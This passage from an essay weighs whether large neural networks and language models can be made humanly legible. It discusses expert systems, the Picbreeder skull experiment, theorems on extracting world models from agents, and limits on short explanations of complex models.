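1a3orn is still hopeful about reading these models. An astronomer in 1600 might have looked at Tycho Brahe's enormous tables and called the planets' movements inscrutable, but Kepler found his laws in those tables. One commenter agreed with the main thesis but objected that the networks' structure adds its own difficulties, including superposition.

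John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument about older kinds of model in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). A textbook causal model might contain boxes labelled season, rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement, joined by arrows. The model looks easy to understand because of these labels, but its mathematics doesn't use them. If someone replaced them with random strings, the model would make the same predictions, but a reader would have to work out what each box stood for, as with neurons. Wentworth adds that labels can mislead, since a box labelled "tree" may not reliably represent trees.

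Several commenters thought he had gone too far. One compared a probabilistic model with *M* unlabelled numbers to a neural network with *N*, both modelling the same problem. The probabilistic model is clearly easier to read if *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, but nobody can read either if *M* is a trillion and *N* is a quadrillion. Another argued that probabilistic models at least separate a system's beliefs from its method of inference, and that any such separation would be hard to find in a neural network.

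A third gave examples of large programs that people can still understand, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. No single person understands the whole of any of these programs, but teams can build and improve them. They are good evidence that a complex program can stay legible, but each covers a part of the world whose rules people had already worked out, which isn't true of most of what a chatbot knows.

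### A chatbot written by hand

A commenter on 1a3orn's post imagined a huge team of skilled programmers writing a version of ChatGPT in clean, well-commented Python. It would use a chess engine to play chess, an algebra package to solve equations, and a rhyme checker and syllable counter to write poems. It would also have a giant list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If somebody changed that entry to Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada instead of those about Antarctica.

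The commenter asked whether readable parts could form a program as capable as ChatGPT, and whether an algorithm could generate the code, since writing it by hand would take far too long. No one has built such a program. The penguin entry would need exceptions, because penguins live in South Africa, the Galápagos and many zoos, and every part of the program that reasons about animals would have to apply those exceptions consistently. XCON's maintainers struggled with similar interactions between parts of a far smaller program.

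### If complexity is the cause

If the defence is right that complex knowledge makes systems both capable and hard to read, a hand-coded chatbot as good as a language model would be hard to read too. Hand-coded systems were readable mainly while they contained little knowledge. They lost because people couldn't write knowledge down fast enough, so their loss is not evidence against legibility. On this view, *b*, the benefit of opacity itself in the earlier scoring model, would be zero.

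This would still be bad for safety, because developers who wanted a highly capable system would have no legible option. The defence therefore supports one version of the opaque reading, but its argument is about complexity and would be just as strong if expert systems had never existed.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues for the stronger conclusion from the history of expert systems. It claims that a complete set of readable rules for what a language model does would amount to an expert system, and that expert systems never had the abilities that make language models valuable. But people wrote the rules in the expert systems that failed. Rules extracted from a trained network would contain what the network had learned, and could succeed where hand-written rules had failed. People might be able to read knowledge that a machine has found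 even though they failed to write it by hand. Perhaps no manageable set of rules exists, but the history of expert systems doesn't establish that.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

One experiment comes close to holding competence fixed while changing legibility. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows what the network does for every possible input. Each neuron's activity also forms a picture, so people can see how the network builds its output.

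The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures without a fixed goal by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. The researchers trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard training method. The two pictures look identical.

The networks are very different inside. The Picbreeder network represents the skull's left–right symmetry early and uses it throughout, and it has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained copy is a patchwork with no clear symmetry until the last layer, and changing a weight produces meaningless distortions.

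If two networks give the same output for every input, they compute the same function, so the function's Kolmogorov complexity can't explain why one network is easier to read than the other. The difference must come from how each network arrived at the function and stored it. Such a pair is a counterexample to the idea that what a system can do determines how legible it is.

But the networks are tiny, people guided the breeding by taste, and nobody knows how to produce a large language model in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that disorganised networks also generalise worse. They report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They admit that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models, which could mean either that the disorder has gone or that it is still there but harder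 to detect.

### Getting a model of the world out of an agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that gives some support to both sides. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as *n* steps. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a particular result. Somebody who can watch the agent's choices can estimate *P* with an error of at most

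√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.035 for goals of 501. Agents that can handle longer plans must therefore contain more accurate information about how their world works, as the complexity defence would predict.

The proof also shows how to extract that information. A researcher offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. For example, if an agent chooses "open the door more than 60 times in 100 attempts" over "60 times or fewer", but chooses "70 times or fewer" over "more than 70 times", the door probably opens on 60–70% of attempts. This works without access to the agent's weights. In a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

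The result is a table of probabilities. For a realistic world, the table would be much too large to read, although people could look up the entries they cared about. It describes the world but doesn't show how the agent uses its knowledge to plan. The original proof requires an agent that sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that condition and also covers agents that act partly at random, though their behaviour gives less accurate estimates.

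### What a short explanation has to leave out

Rao (2025) proved in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must disagree with it on some inputs. This is almost true by definition, because a simpler program that agreed with the model on every input would compute the same function, and the model's function would then be simpler than we supposed.

This result alone doesn't show how large the disagreement is, which matters much more than whether it exists. An explanation that is wrong once in a billion cases may be good enough for most purposes. Rao also shows that the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input can take ten values, a table of every combination needs 100 entries for two inputs and ten billion for ten. But explanations that cover only a small region of possible inputs can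 be far simpler. For example, a borrower who wants to know why a lender refused a loan doesn't need an account of every possible application.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) similarly concludes that developers who want short explanations in complex settings must give up either some performance or some of the explanations' accuracy. It also concedes that a long explanation can be easy to understand, giving the example of "01" repeated a million times.

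Hendrycks and Hiscott make the practical version of this argument in AI Frontiers. They doubt that anyone could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, in a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. They suggest that if someone could, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

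They are probably right that no paragraph can replace a large model, but an explanation doesn't have to replace the thing it explains. A doctor can explain a fever in a sentence without being able to reconstruct the patient's immune system. Hinton's point also depends on people being able to find the simple rules that exist, and people had not found Lion's six lines before a search did.

Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A short summary usually keeps the main pattern and drops the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. A summary that described KataGo's judgement accurately for nearly all ordinary positions could easily have missed the ring.

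Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the record of interpretability research, whose returns they consider "roughly nonexistent". One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. In 2021, researchers thought they knew what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried other texts. A DeepMind team spent months studying how a model with 70 billion weights did one task, and the team's explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

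This record is a good reason to distrust confident explanations of large models. It is weaker evidence that such explanations are impossible, because nobody had trained those networks to be readable. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own comparison with the weather leaves room for a higher-level understanding, since meteorologists can explain a storm in terms of pressure and temperature without following every molecule. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out equally useful high-level patterns in large networks, but researchers have to look to find out whether they exist.
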